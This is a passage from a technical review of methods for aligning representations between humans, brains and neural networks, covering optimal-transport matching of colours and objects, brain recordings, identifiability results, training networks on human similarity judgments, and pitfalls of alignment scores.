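| RGB | 0.60 | 5 (5.4%) |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 (7.5%) |

A random matching would get one colour right on average. GPT-4 succeeded where RGB and LAB failed, so it is unlikely to have simply applied one of these formulas to the hex codes. GPT-3.5 had a lower correlation than LAB but more correct matches, and its transport plan tended to match colours with similar ones.

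GPT-4's and LAB's correlations with the human ratings differ by only 0.06, yet GPT-4 matches 85 colours and LAB matches 4. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that the matching reveals detailed differences that correlation misses. This is probably part of the explanation, but the matching rate also tends to be either very high or very low. If the optimal plan places the whole set of colours the wrong way round, nearly every colour counts as an error, even if much of the structure fits. The LAB plan did fail across the whole set, since similar colours did not end up near each other.

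Such a failure may occur because a wrong matching fits the distances better than the true one, or because the 500 runs missed the true one. The experimenter knows the true pairs and can calculate their cost. If the true pairs have a lower cost than the selected plan, the search failed, and the low matching rate is no evidence of a difference in structure.

The colour-blind group serves as a control. Its ratings correlated at 0.67 with GPT-4's, but the search matched only one colour out of 93, so two sets of sensible colour ratings don't automatically align. GPT-4's ratings match those of people with typical colour vision, but not those of the colour-blind group.

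The match was found in ratings averaged over hundreds of people, not in internal states. Kawakita and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's embeddings, so they say it remains unclear whether the model represents colours internally as people do. They also note that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that GPT's training text was presumably mostly English, so a shared language may have contributed to the match. When they showed colour patches to the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, the matching rate was slightly lower than with hex codes.

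The human ratings come from an earlier project by the same group, *Is my "red" your "red"?*, which compared people with one another. A paired comparison assumes that one person's experience of red corresponds to another's, which rules out the possibility that it corresponds to their experience of blue. Without this assumption, groups of people with typical vision still aligned correctly, but the colour-blind group did not align with them. The comparisons used group averages, and in a University of Tokyo press release the researchers describe alignment between individuals as future work.

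Other evidence suggests that the structure is stable across ages. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that Japanese children aged 3 to 12 and Chinese children aged 6 to 8 rated the similarity of nine colours in nearly the same way as Japanese adults. Ratings differed slightly for some combinations, and these differences shrank as the children got older.

### Everyday objects and 27 vision models

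Objects are a harder test than colours because there are more of them and they differ in more ways. Takahashi and colleagues compared the THINGS embedding of 1,854 objects with 27 vision models, three of them untrained. The other 24 fall into four groups. Supervised models learn to predict labels. Self-supervised models learn from images alone, for example by giving similar representations to two altered copies of one photograph. The third group starts with self-supervised training and then learns from labels. The fourth group, CLIP models, learns to match images with captions.

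| Training | Typical RSA correlation | Matching rate, cheapest plan | Matching rate, best of 500 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.5 | around 20% for some models | mostly around 10% or higher |
| Self-supervised, then labels | 0.45 | around 10% for some models | mostly around 10% |
| Supervised | 0.4 | around 10% for some models | mostly around 10% |
| Self-supervised only | 0.4 | chance level | at most 1.46% |

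The main exceptions in the RSA column are two versions of a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The model's correlation was about 0.1 without labels and 0.25 with them.

RSA scores differ little between the groups, but matching rates differ widely. The best CLIP model matched 486 of the 1,854 objects (26.2 per cent), while SimCLR, a self-supervised model, matched none. Even a correlation of about 0.4 under the true labels did not help the search match individual objects.

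Takahashi and colleagues suspected that the correlations came mainly from broad categories. If both systems place animals close together and far from vehicles, the two matrices will correlate even if one places dogs beside wolves and the other beside frogs. To test this, they counted a match as correct if it paired an object with any member of the same category, using 20 categories such as food, tools and furniture. The best CLIP models scored about 50 per cent on this measure and the best supervised ones over 40 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent by chance.

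Matching accuracy for the self-supervised models stayed at chance even for categories. But when the researchers clustered each model's representations without using the human data, the clusters of several self-supervised models agreed with the human categories about as well as those of supervised models. Both results can hold because a system can contain human-like categories whose arrangement gives too little information to tell which is which. For example, if two systems both have tight clusters for animals, vehicles and food, and the clusters are all equally far apart, then all six ways of matching the clusters fit the distances equally well.

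For the last column of the table, Takahashi and colleagues instead chose the plan with the highest matching rate among all 500. Calculating a matching rate requires the true pairs, so someone with truly unpaired data could not choose a plan this way. The researchers include this result because the matching rate can differ sharply between plans of similar cost, so the lowest-cost plan may happen to have a low matching rate.

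Choosing the best of many plans raises the score expected from luck. To adjust for this, the researchers generated 500 random plans, recorded the highest matching rate among them, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. A single random matching of 1,854 objects gets one right on average (0.05 per cent), while the best of 500 usually gets about five right (0.27 per cent). Most models trained with labels or captions score far higher, at around 10 per cent. The highest self-supervised score, 1.46 per cent or 27 objects, is also better than luck, although the paper describes these models as at chance. But that score requires little detailed agreement, since a plan that got all 20 categories right and chose at random within each would match about 20 objects.

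The adjustment accounts for luck, but choosing the best plan still requires knowing the correct pairs. For most of the models trained with labels or captions, the search found a plan that matched about one object in ten, but a lower-cost plan matched hardly any. The distances contained some information about individual objects, but minimizing the cost selected the wrong plan.

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps networks to develop detailed, human-like object representations. Several models improved a great deal after training on labels, which supports this. But language can't be sufficient, because most models trained with labels or captions scored near chance under the optimal transport plan. The three CLIP models the researchers single out learned from smaller image collections, and none used the extra-large collection in the study. Architecture and training images also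 varied between models. The odd-one-out task encourages people to judge by meaning more than by appearance, which may favour models trained with words.

### Brain responses from eight people

In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tried to match brain recordings from different people. They used data from all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who each saw thousands of images up to three times. Most of these images were unique to one participant, and the researchers kept 515 shared images for the final test.

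They first trained a separate encoder for each person, which turned responses from about 85,000 voxels into a list of 128 numbers. The training used only repeated showings of the same image to the same person. It gave more weight to voxels that responded consistently, and it used a form of CCA that handles several tables to find combinations of voxels that were stable across repeats. A small network then refined the result. These embeddings correctly matched one showing of an image to another showing of it, out of 515 candidates, 82 per cent of the time.

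The next step was to carry one person's embeddings into another's space and check whether the nearest response belonged to the same image. The results are averages over all 56 ordered pairs of people:

| Method | Data used to align two people | Correct image ranked first | Average rank of the correct image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Up to 485 other shared images, paired | 88.2% | 1.7 |
| Rotation, paired | Up to 485 other shared images, paired | 88.2% | 1.7 |
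| Rotation, unpaired | Images unique to each person | 78.0% | 2.7 |
| Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein on the embeddings | The 515 test images, order unknown | 46.5% | 81 |
| Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein on raw principal components | The 515 test images, order unknown | 1.1% | 166 |
| Chance | | 0.2% | 258 |

The unpaired rotation comes within about ten percentage points of the paired methods, even though the recordings are noisy. Like the unpaired version of CCA, the method starts by matching cluster centres. It then builds provisional pairs, fits a rotation to them, and alternately improves the pairs and the rotation. Different random starts gave different rotations, so the researchers produced ten for each ordered pair of people. Without using image labels, they kept the set that was most consistent across people, meaning that going from the first person to the second and then to the third gave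 nearly the same result as going directly from the first to the third. Combining all the rotations into one common space raised the success rate from 78 to 82 per cent.

The table doesn't compare the methods fairly, because they used different data. CCA used paired data. The unpaired rotation used each person's own large set of images and the consistency check over eight people. Gromov-Wasserstein used only the 515 test images, and it had to match them directly instead of learning a map that works for new images. The result therefore doesn't show how well Gromov-Wasserstein would do with the larger sets and the same consistency check.

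Gromov-Wasserstein's success rate depended heavily on the representations. On raw principal components of the voxel responses, it did barely better than no alignment, which found the right image 0.7 per cent of the time. On the learned embeddings, it found the right image nearly half the time, and the RSA correlation between people rose from 0.39 to 0.64. Removing noise within each person seems to have mattered more than any detail of the matching algorithm.

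Gromov-Wasserstein's errors were also large, with the correct image ranked 81st on average. Another baseline, which first mapped each brain into the space of a vision model, ranked the correct image first about equally often (48 per cent), but its average rank was 5.5. Gromov-Wasserstein therefore seems to have failed completely in many cases, as with the LAB colours, rather than confusing similar images. Part of the gap in average rank may come from how the plan ranks images, because a sharp plan gives almost no weight to any image beyond the first few.

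All of these comparisons are between people. The eight encoders also had the same architecture and training objective, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the shared geometry. In a separate experiment, they used paired data to map vision and language models onto the brain embeddings. They identified the right image at most 29 per cent of the time with a rotation-like map and at most 51 per cent with a more flexible linear map. The common space for the eight people reached 82 per cent without using any paired data across people. The networks in this test contained much of the information in the brain responses, but their geometry resembled a person's less closely than another person's did.

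### When the distances determine the match

Two papers from 2026 study when an unpaired matching has a single right answer. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) defines an alignment as identifiable if only one map between two latent spaces preserves both the distances and the distribution of the data. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the data have no symmetry, meaning no rearrangement of the points that leaves both the distances and the distribution unchanged.

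If data points cover a sphere evenly, every rotation looks the same, so the distances can't determine how to turn one sphere onto another. If the points concentrate around one place, that place has to match its counterpart, but the sphere can still rotate around it or be reflected. Three concentrations of different sizes in suitable positions leave only one possible alignment. Syrota and colleagues prove that distributions typically have no symmetries. An arbitrarily small change to a distribution can remove all its symmetries, and a small enough further change can't bring them back.

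The theorem requires the two systems to assign the same distances to the same data, which the stretched code in the section on CCA would not do. Syrota and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance through a decoder, the part of a model that turns a latent representation back into an image. The distance between two representations is then how much the image changes along a path between them. Stretching a latent dimension doesn't affect this distance, because the decoder still produces the same images along the path.

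They tested the idea on pairs of image models that assumed different distributions for their latent representations. On small images of handwritten digits and clothing, ordinary latent distances in the two models correlated at 0.71 for digits and 0.61 for clothing, while distances measured through the decoder correlated above 0.97. When both models encoded the same images, matching by ordinary distances found the right counterpart for 35 per cent of the digits and 68 per cent of the clothes. Matching by decoder-based distances found it for at least 99 per cent. Human similarity judgments have no decoder, so researchers have to use the distances the judgments provide, and the theorem's condition may not hold.

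It also matters whether the two systems encode the same items. Syrota and colleagues prove that if they do, and only the order is unknown, the best matching is almost always unique. This holds even for points drawn uniformly from a sphere, because the distances within a random sample all differ, as in the triangle with sides 1, 2 and 2.5. If the systems encode separate samples, no item has an exact counterpart, and the best plan approaches the true alignment only as the samples grow and only if the underlying distribution has no symmetry.

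These guarantees cover the optimal plan, which a search may not find, and the guarantee for the same items assumes noiseless distances. The colour and THINGS studies and the Gromov-Wasserstein tests on brain responses all matched the same items in an unknown order, which is the easier case. Their failures therefore come from differences between the two sets of distances, from noise, or from searches that stopped at a local optimum that was not the best overall.

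To make the search more reliable, Syrota and colleagues start with an easier problem. They match items by their lists of distances to all other items, ignoring which item each distance leads to. In the first triangle, the lists for A, B and C are (1, 2), (1, 2.5) and (2, 2.5), which are enough to tell the three points apart. This is an ordinary transport problem, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The method then shifts gradually towards the full Gromov-Wasserstein objective, starting each stage from the previous stage's plan.

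The method can still fail when the data are nearly symmetric. In a collection of celebrity photographs, a face and its mirror image are almost equally common, so flipping every face hardly changes the data. The method succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts, compared with 25 for Gromov-Wasserstein alone. In every failed attempt, it matched faces to their mirror images at least 87 per cent of the time and to the correct faces at most 11 per cent of the time.

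Random samples rarely have an exact symmetry, but experimenters often choose stimuli that do. Xu and Kanan study sets of nine evenly spaced hues with equal saturation and brightness. In a colour model that treats hue as an angle, these hues form a regular ring, and 18 rotations and reflections leave all the distances between them unchanged. Evenly spaced musical tones, line orientations and directions of motion have the same problem.

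More computing barely helps in such a case. When Xu and Kanan increased the number of random starts from 5 to 320, the average error on a simulated ring fell only from 0.638 to 0.623. The method matched nine irregularly placed points correctly at every setting. With real human judgments of the nine hues, more starts raised exact recovery from 62 to 100 per cent, because people do not see evenly spaced hues as evenly different. The experimenters could not have relied on this before collecting the data.

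Adding more stimuli of the same kind doesn't help either. When Xu and Kanan went from 6 hues to 72, the ambiguity remained because the hues still formed a ring. Varying saturation and brightness removed it. They propose checking a set in advance by finding the wrong matching that best preserves the internal distances while moving at least half of the items a long way. Considering every wrong matching would be misleading, because large sets contain near-duplicates that can be swapped with little change to the distances and little harm. Their measure is zero for the nine hues, 0.33 for the 93 colours from the GPT study, and 0.224 for 200 THINGS objects. A value of zero proves that the set is ambiguous, but a positive value is less conclusive because the computer can't check every matching.

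They then tested whether better colours improve actual alignments. They took 93 sets of representations from 12 vision models, split the units of each set in half, and matched the two halves, so the right answer was known. With the evenly spaced hues, 75 per cent of the alignments misplaced at least half of the colours badly. With nine random colours the figure was 15 per cent, and with nine colours chosen to maximise their measure it was 2 per cent. They chose those colours without looking at any of the models. Even with these colours, only 53 per cent of the alignments were completely correct.

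### What a few known pairs add

Comparisons between a person and a network can usually be paired, because researchers can show the network every image that the person saw. The colour and THINGS studies withheld the true pairs to make the test harder. But pairs can be missing when two people took part in different studies, or when only a small part of the data overlaps. A few known pairs can then improve the matching considerably.

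In the symmetric triangle, one known pair is enough, because knowing that B matches B rules out swapping B and C. For the celebrity faces, one known pair could in principle separate the true alignment from the mirrored one, if that face is not itself symmetrical. Syrota and colleagues show that if the true map preserves distances, a space with $d$ dimensions needs only $d+1$ pairs, as long as the points are reasonably spread out but close enough together for the shortest paths between them to be unique. On a flat plane, that means three points that don't lie on a line.

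For the 128-dimensional brain embeddings, the same rule gives 129 pairs. Noise and imperfectly preserved distances increase the number needed in practice. In the study of eight people, adding as many as 485 pairs raised the success rate of a rotation from 78 to 88 per cent. The unpaired data already contained most of the information the pairs could provide, at least for embeddings as clean as these.

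Known pairs help more when distances differ between the systems. Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, align separately trained models using 100 to 500 pairs and large unpaired collections. They describe every item by its similarities to the known pairs, called anchors. If the anchors are a dog, a car and a tomato, a wolf might have similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 in one system and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in the other. Both lists use the same anchors in the same order, so they can serve as coordinates in a shared space, and ordinary entropic transport can match the items. The bridge cost of Gholamzadeh and Sajid uses only one known pair for each match.

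The fixed column totals of a transport plan prevent a few points from collecting a large share of the matches. Matching each item to its nearest neighbour would be simpler, but in high-dimensional spaces a few points tend to be the nearest neighbours of many others. Kordes and Dorent then train two small networks to reproduce the plan, so that new items don't require another round of matching.

Randomly chosen anchors tend to cluster along the directions in which the data vary most, which gives those directions too much influence on the similarities. Kordes and Dorent correct for this with an adjustable setting that ranges from no correction to full correction, where the comparison becomes equivalent to CCA without regularisation. As with the partial whitening of Williams and colleagues, stronger correction relies more on directions that a few hundred anchors can't estimate well.

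Kordes and Dorent report that their method matches images with text, and molecules with text, better than earlier methods that use the same number of anchors. They did not test it on human data, but existing recordings contain enough pairs for a trial. The 100 images that the THINGS participants saw repeatedly could serve as fairly clean anchors, and the images they saw once could serve as the unpaired collection. The network can process all of these images too, so researchers could hide the remaining pairs during training and use them to check the result.

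## Training networks on measured human data

BiCA's surrogate network used no human data. When researchers train a network on measured human data, the human side of the loss is a fixed set of recordings or judgments. They usually also test the network on something the added loss doesn't measure, such as classifying new photographs. Any improvement there could come from the human content of the data or from a side effect of the extra training. Repeating the training with scrambled data helps distinguish between these causes.

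### Deep CCA with recordings from monkeys

In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, Pirlot (2022) used deep CCA to align an image classifier with recordings from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The recordings come from three fully anaesthetised macaques, not from people. In each of ten sessions, electrodes recorded about 100 neurons while 956 greyscale images were shown. Pirlot used PCA to reduce each session's recordings to 80 numbers per image, then combined the sessions into 800 numbers per image.

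The classifier, CORnet-Z, is a small convolutional network whose four layers take their names from visual areas of the brain. It learns to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. During training, its first layer also processes the images the monkeys saw. Deep CCA compares this layer's output with the recordings, using ten outputs on each side, and the loss includes the average of the ten canonical correlations, $\bar\rho$:

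$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda\,\bar\rho.$$

The best weight was $\lambda = 0.75$. Pirlot then repeated the training with three kinds of scrambled data. The results below give the share of photographs in the right class and the share in the right one of 20 broader groups:

| Data in the deep CCA term | Right class | Right group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.38% | 59.33% |
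| Monkey recordings | 52.61% | 64.61% |
| Recordings shuffled among the images | 52.34% | 63.50% |
| Noise with the recordings' mean and spread | 52.31% | 64.19% |
| Standard bell-curve noise | 52.26% | 64.11% |

Training on the recordings raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, but training on Gaussian noise instead produced 93 per cent of that gain. Pirlot also tested robustness by altering the test photographs slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. All four versions withstood these alterations better than the original classifier did at most of the strengths tested. They performed about equally well against weak alterations, but the versions trained on noise did better against stronger ones than the version trained on real recordings.

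Pirlot concedes that the neural data may matter less than expected, but the thesis's abstract concludes that making a network more brain-like improves it. The controls don't support that conclusion. Networks trained with the neural recordings score slightly higher than the controls on every accuracy measure, but their advantage in identifying the right class is only 0.3 to 0.4 points, based on five runs per condition.

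Noise could help in at least two ways. With ten outputs and batches of 50 images, the formula from the section on CCA gives a largest correlation of 0.8 for unrelated data, and networks with three layers of 1,024 units can then memorise 956 images. Memorisation requires the classifier's first layer to keep the images distinguishable, which may also help it classify photographs. The other possibility is that $\lambda = 0.75$ helps by cutting the weight of the classification term to a quarter, which acts much like a lower learning rate under plain gradient descent. Accuracy at this setting was still rising when training ended, while the original classifier's accuracy had levelled off. A run with the reduced weight and no deep CCA term would test this explanation.

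The gain was also much smaller on a stronger network, ResNet-50, which went from 68.14 to at most 68.61 per cent. Larger values of $\lambda$ made it worse.

### Fitting a linear map to human judgments

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from THINGS. They kept a trained image network fixed and learned a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that turn each representation $x$ into $Wx+b$. The loss is low when the similarities between the transformed representations predict people's choices under the same formula that SPoSE uses.

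The first version, called naive, penalizes the squared entries of $W$ to prevent overfitting. Suppose a network uses one number to separate animals from plants and another to separate terriers from spaniels, and $W$ multiplies them by $w_1$ and $w_2$. The THINGS triplets contain randomly chosen objects, so people mostly judge them by broad category. The second number hardly affects the predictions, so the penalty $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ shrinks $w_2$ towards zero, which puts terriers and spaniels in nearly the same place.

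The repaired version, called gLocal, instead penalises the distance between $W$ and the nearest multiple of the identity matrix. In the example, this penalty is $\lambda(w_1-w_2)^2/2$. It pulls $w_2$ towards $w_1$, so the distinction between the dogs survives unless the judgments contradict it. A further term protects each image's neighbourhood:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda \min_{c}\|W-cI\|_F^2.$$

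$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}$ measures how much the transformation changes each image's relationship to its closest neighbours. An image's similarities to all other images are converted into probabilities, with most of the weight on the closest ones, and the term grows if the transformation changes these probabilities. It uses unlabelled ImageNet photographs, so it needs no human judgments.

In a large CLIP model, the naive map preserved the nearest neighbour of only 12.2 per cent of 50,000 images. The new penalty alone raised this to 73.7 per cent, and adding the local term raised it to 76.3 per cent, so most of the repair came from the penalty. Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested one version of the model on tasks outside the loss:

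| Test | Original | Naive map | Repaired map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human odd-one-out choices | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Classification from five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Detecting images from outside a class | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

In the last row, guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. The two maps agree with people equally well, but their accuracy from five examples differs by 22 points. Training a network to agree more closely with human judgments therefore doesn't reliably improve it, because the result depends on what else the training changes.

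The repaired map helped most on tasks that involve broad categories. In one such task, Entity-13, the classifier learns 13 categories from some of their members and is tested on others. Accuracy rose from 65.3 to 71.9 per cent. On the ordinary classes of CIFAR-100 it rose only from 72.2 to 73.0 per cent, and for two other CLIP models it fell slightly. Networks trained only to label ImageNet photographs improved on Entity-13 and a similar task but hardly at all elsewhere. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use, in which case no linear map could recover them.

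As a control, they trained the map on false answers, always naming an object that the person had not picked as the odd one out. This either left the representations unchanged or made the network much worse, so training on triplets isn't enough by itself. The control is less informative than Pirlot's because the false answers are systematically wrong and so contain misleading information, whereas random answers would contain none.

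### Passing human judgments on through a teacher

A linear map can only stretch and mix what a network's last layer already contains. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a paper that *Nature* published in 2025, changed the networks themselves. Updating a whole network on 1,854 objects could easily overfit, so they used the human data to build a much larger artificial dataset, AligNet:

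1. They fitted a linear map from a large image model, SigLIP, to the THINGS judgments. The combination is the teacher.
2. They ran the ImageNet photographs through the teacher and grouped them into clusters.
3. They formed triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher assigned each pair a probability of being the most similar.
4. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

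The teacher is a surrogate network that, unlike BiCA's, was fitted to human choices. It predicts 61.7 per cent of held-out choices. Disagreement between people limits the achievable accuracy to about 67 per cent.

The teacher's probabilities also show how clear each choice is. In the triplet of tomato, lipstick and rock from the first section, the probabilities were 67 per cent for the tomato and lipstick and 24 and 9 per cent for the other two pairs. A student that gives each pair a probability of one third has a KL divergence of 0.27 from these. A student that gives 98 per cent to the tomato and lipstick and 1 per cent to each other pair has a divergence of 0.72, although it makes the most common human choice. The loss therefore penalises certainty about triplets on which people disagree.

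To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. The table gives the range across models of agreement with the majority answer:

| Objects in the triplet | Before | After | One person with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

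A model can score higher than a typical person because the majority answer averages out individual quirks. The student models' uncertainty also became more humanlike, as its correlation with people's response times on the broad triplets rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

For example, an ordinary image classifier placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures or backgrounds before the training, and near other animals after it. This should help when a network has to learn the category "animal" from one picture of a lizard. With a single labelled example per class, the students' accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy also rose for all models on four tests that, like Entity-13, use different members of each category for training and testing. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage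 points.

These gains are broader than those from the linear map, but the human judgments may not be the only cause. Smaller networks often improve when they learn from a larger one, and the students here learn what SigLIP learned about images as well as the human adjustment. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a student with a model trained without the human alignment. When the two disagreed, every participant agreed more often with the aligned student. This is good evidence that the judgments made the representations more human-like, but it doesn't show that they improved accuracy on other tasks.

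### Similarity that depends on context

Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their method gives each pair of images a fixed similarity, whereas people's judgments depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth image to each triplet as context. In its example, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. With a deer as context, people pick the canoe as the odd one out, while a model without context picks the dog.

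The method multiplies the representations by a matrix $A_c$, which a small network computes from the context image $c$. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is then $x_i^\top A_c x_j$. Suppose the representations have two coordinates, "animal" and "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the horse and cart at (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the horse and cart has a similarity of 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the context image is a deer and its matrix doubles the weight of the animal coordinate and halves that of the vehicle coordinate, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out.

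Born and colleagues tested this on more than 125,000 triplets. For three networks already trained with AligNet, a new linear map without context predicted 59 to 60 per cent of choices, and the context-sensitive version predicted 67 to 69 per cent. The abstract's "up to 15%" improvement is relative. Context also made AligNet training less important for some networks. With the context-sensitive step, AligNet training added only 0.3 points for SigLIP, but still added 13 for a network trained on labels.

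The size of the gain is hard to interpret because participants never compared the three images in each triplet with one another. In the original experiment, people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues used the central image as context and built each triplet from the two picked images and one of the other six, which they counted as the odd one out. But a person might pick a lorry and a tomato as similar to a red fire engine, the lorry because it is a vehicle and the tomato because it is red, without finding the lorry and the tomato similar to each other.

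A model can also get these triplets right by leaving out the image least similar to the context. The formula allows this. If $A_c = cc^\top$, where $c$ is now the context image's representation, the similarity of two images is the product of their similarities to the context. For images with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to the context, the products are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.24, so the first two images are the most similar pair and the third is the odd one out. A model that never receives the context image can't use this shortcut. Comparing the full method with this rule would show how much of the gain comes from changing which features matter. The study also doesn't test whether context-sensitive representations help with other tasks.

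People's similarity judgments can also depend on the direction of comparison. The psychologist Amos Tversky found that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (Attarian, 2020) reports that letting a model express such asymmetries improves its fit to human judgments. RSA and Gromov-Wasserstein normally use symmetric distances, and the context-dependent similarity above is also symmetric, so none of these methods can represent the effect.

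### Teaching a robot from ranked videos

A robot trained on many demonstrations may pick up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, although its user wants it to hold the bag by the edge. The usual remedy is to train a reward model, which scores the robot's behaviour, on the user's rankings of its attempts. In the robot experiments in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. The paper's method, RAPL, uses the rankings only to adjust the image encoder, then computes the reward with optimal transport.

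The user ranks three videos from best to worst. An encoder turns each frame into a vector, so a video becomes a set of points, and the distance $d$ between two videos is the transport cost between their sets, calculated with Sinkhorn's algorithm. If the user ranks video $i$ first, $j$ second and $k$ third, training raises the probability that $j$ is closer to $i$ than $k$ is:

$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}}.$$

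Distances of 1 and 2 give a probability of 0.73. (The paper defines $d$ with an extra minus sign, which would reverse the ranking and is presumably a misprint.) Once the encoder is ready, the method compares the robot's attempt with a video of preferred behaviour. The reward for each frame $t$ of the attempt is the negative of its share of the transport cost, $-\sum_{s} P_{ts}C_{ts}$, where $s$ runs over the frames of the preferred video.

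Optimal transport ignores the order of the frames. A video and its reverse contain the same points, so the distance between them is zero. The method suits preferences about where to grip an object, but it would work poorly for preferences about the order of steps unless single frames show that order.

Tian and colleagues first tested RAPL with a simulated human that ranks videos by a known reward. With RAPL, a simulated arm that had to push objects together succeeded about 70 per cent of the time using 150 rankings and about 45 per cent using 25. With an ordinary reward model trained on 150 rankings, it succeeded roughly 10 per cent of the time or less, and doubling the rankings helped only slightly. The comparison favours RAPL somewhat, because its reward also uses ten expert demonstrations that the ordinary reward model doesn't use. RAPL's encoder also transferred to a different robot arm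 without new rankings.

For a real robot, they collected 20 human rankings per task and used the resulting reward to generate 200 artificial ones for training. The user then judged 15 attempts. The table gives the share of attempts that matched the user's preference:

| Task | Before training | RAPL, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward model, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward model, 60 rankings | 100 manual labels |
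|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Hold a bag by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

RAPL and the manual labels both average 0.67 across the tasks. A difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so RAPL's lead on the cup and the bag could be luck.

RAPL's 20 rankings each order three videos, so together they contain 60 pairwise comparisons. The claim that RAPL needs five times less human data counts rankings instead, setting 20 of them against the 100 manual labels. If each manual label compares two attempts, as the training procedure requires, RAPL used about 1.7 times fewer comparisons. The ordinary reward model was also trained on rankings, and RAPL did better on average with 20 than that model did with 60.

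### Whether the human content causes the gains

The human rankings clearly matter in the robot study. A general collection of images contains no information about how this user wants a cup held, and three encoders trained without the rankings averaged only 0.17 to 0.37 with the same kind of transport reward. But the rankings concern the same behaviour that the experiment later scores. The result therefore shows that a representation fitted to a person's preferences can help a robot satisfy them, not that human-like representations improve performance in general.

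The linear map and AligNet provide better evidence for the general claim, because their losses don't include classifying photographs. The main rival explanation is that the networks gained knowledge of categories, which they could have learned without measurements of people's similarity judgments. Entity-13 and the related tests take their categories from WordNet, a hierarchical database of concepts, and the THINGS judgments also mostly reflect broad categories, so triplets generated from WordNet might improve the same scores. People wrote WordNet too, but using it doesn't require measuring how anyone represents objects.

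A direct test would train identical students on the same triplets of photographs, giving each student one of four sets of labels: the aligned teacher's, the same teacher's from before alignment, WordNet's, or the aligned teacher's shuffled among the triplets. Students given the first set would have to outperform all the others on new tasks to show that the similarity judgments themselves contribute something. Pirlot's results show why the shuffled labels are necessary. Without similar controls, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the monkey recordings.

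Neither the linear map nor AligNet uses optimal transport or CCA to compare networks with people. CCA could not have replaced the loss based on human data in the linear method, because canonical correlations don't change under invertible linear maps, so every invertible $W$ would give the same score.

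## How a high alignment score can mislead

A high alignment score can come from overfitting to a small sample, from a code that reverses every input, or from a symmetric set of stimuli. Even without these problems, two systems can score high and encode different things.

### Turning noise into a high score

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested what a high score guarantees. They took electrode recordings from five studies of monkeys and, for each study, filled a table of the same size with random numbers. They then adjusted the numbers step by step to make them more similar to the recordings, until the score was close to its maximum of 1. During this process, they trained a simple classifier to read information about the monkeys' task from the synthetic data. In two of the studies, for example, the monkeys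 watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion, and the classifier predicted which one they were attending to.

For one of these two studies, synthetic data with a CKA score near 1 still revealed less about the monkeys' task than the recordings did. The same was true of linear regression without held-out data and, at some settings, of cross-validated ridge regression.

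No fixed value counts as a good score, because a good score depends on both the measure and the recordings. Cloos and colleagues also noted the score at which the synthetic data contained about 90 per cent of the task information in the recordings. For one set of recordings, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For one measure, the angle that remains after the best rotation (rescaled so that 1 is perfect), it was about 0.5 for one set of recordings and 0.8 for another.

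The main reason is that some measures depend mostly on the directions with the most variance. Suppose the recordings have two uncorrelated components with variances of 10 and 1. A model reproduces the first exactly but has unrelated noise of the same variance in place of the second. The squared variances determine CKA, which is $10^2/(10^2+1^2)$, or 0.99. Other measures give very different scores for the same model:

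| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 |
| Cosine of the angle after the best rotation | 0.91 |
| The same angle, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.73 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.50 |

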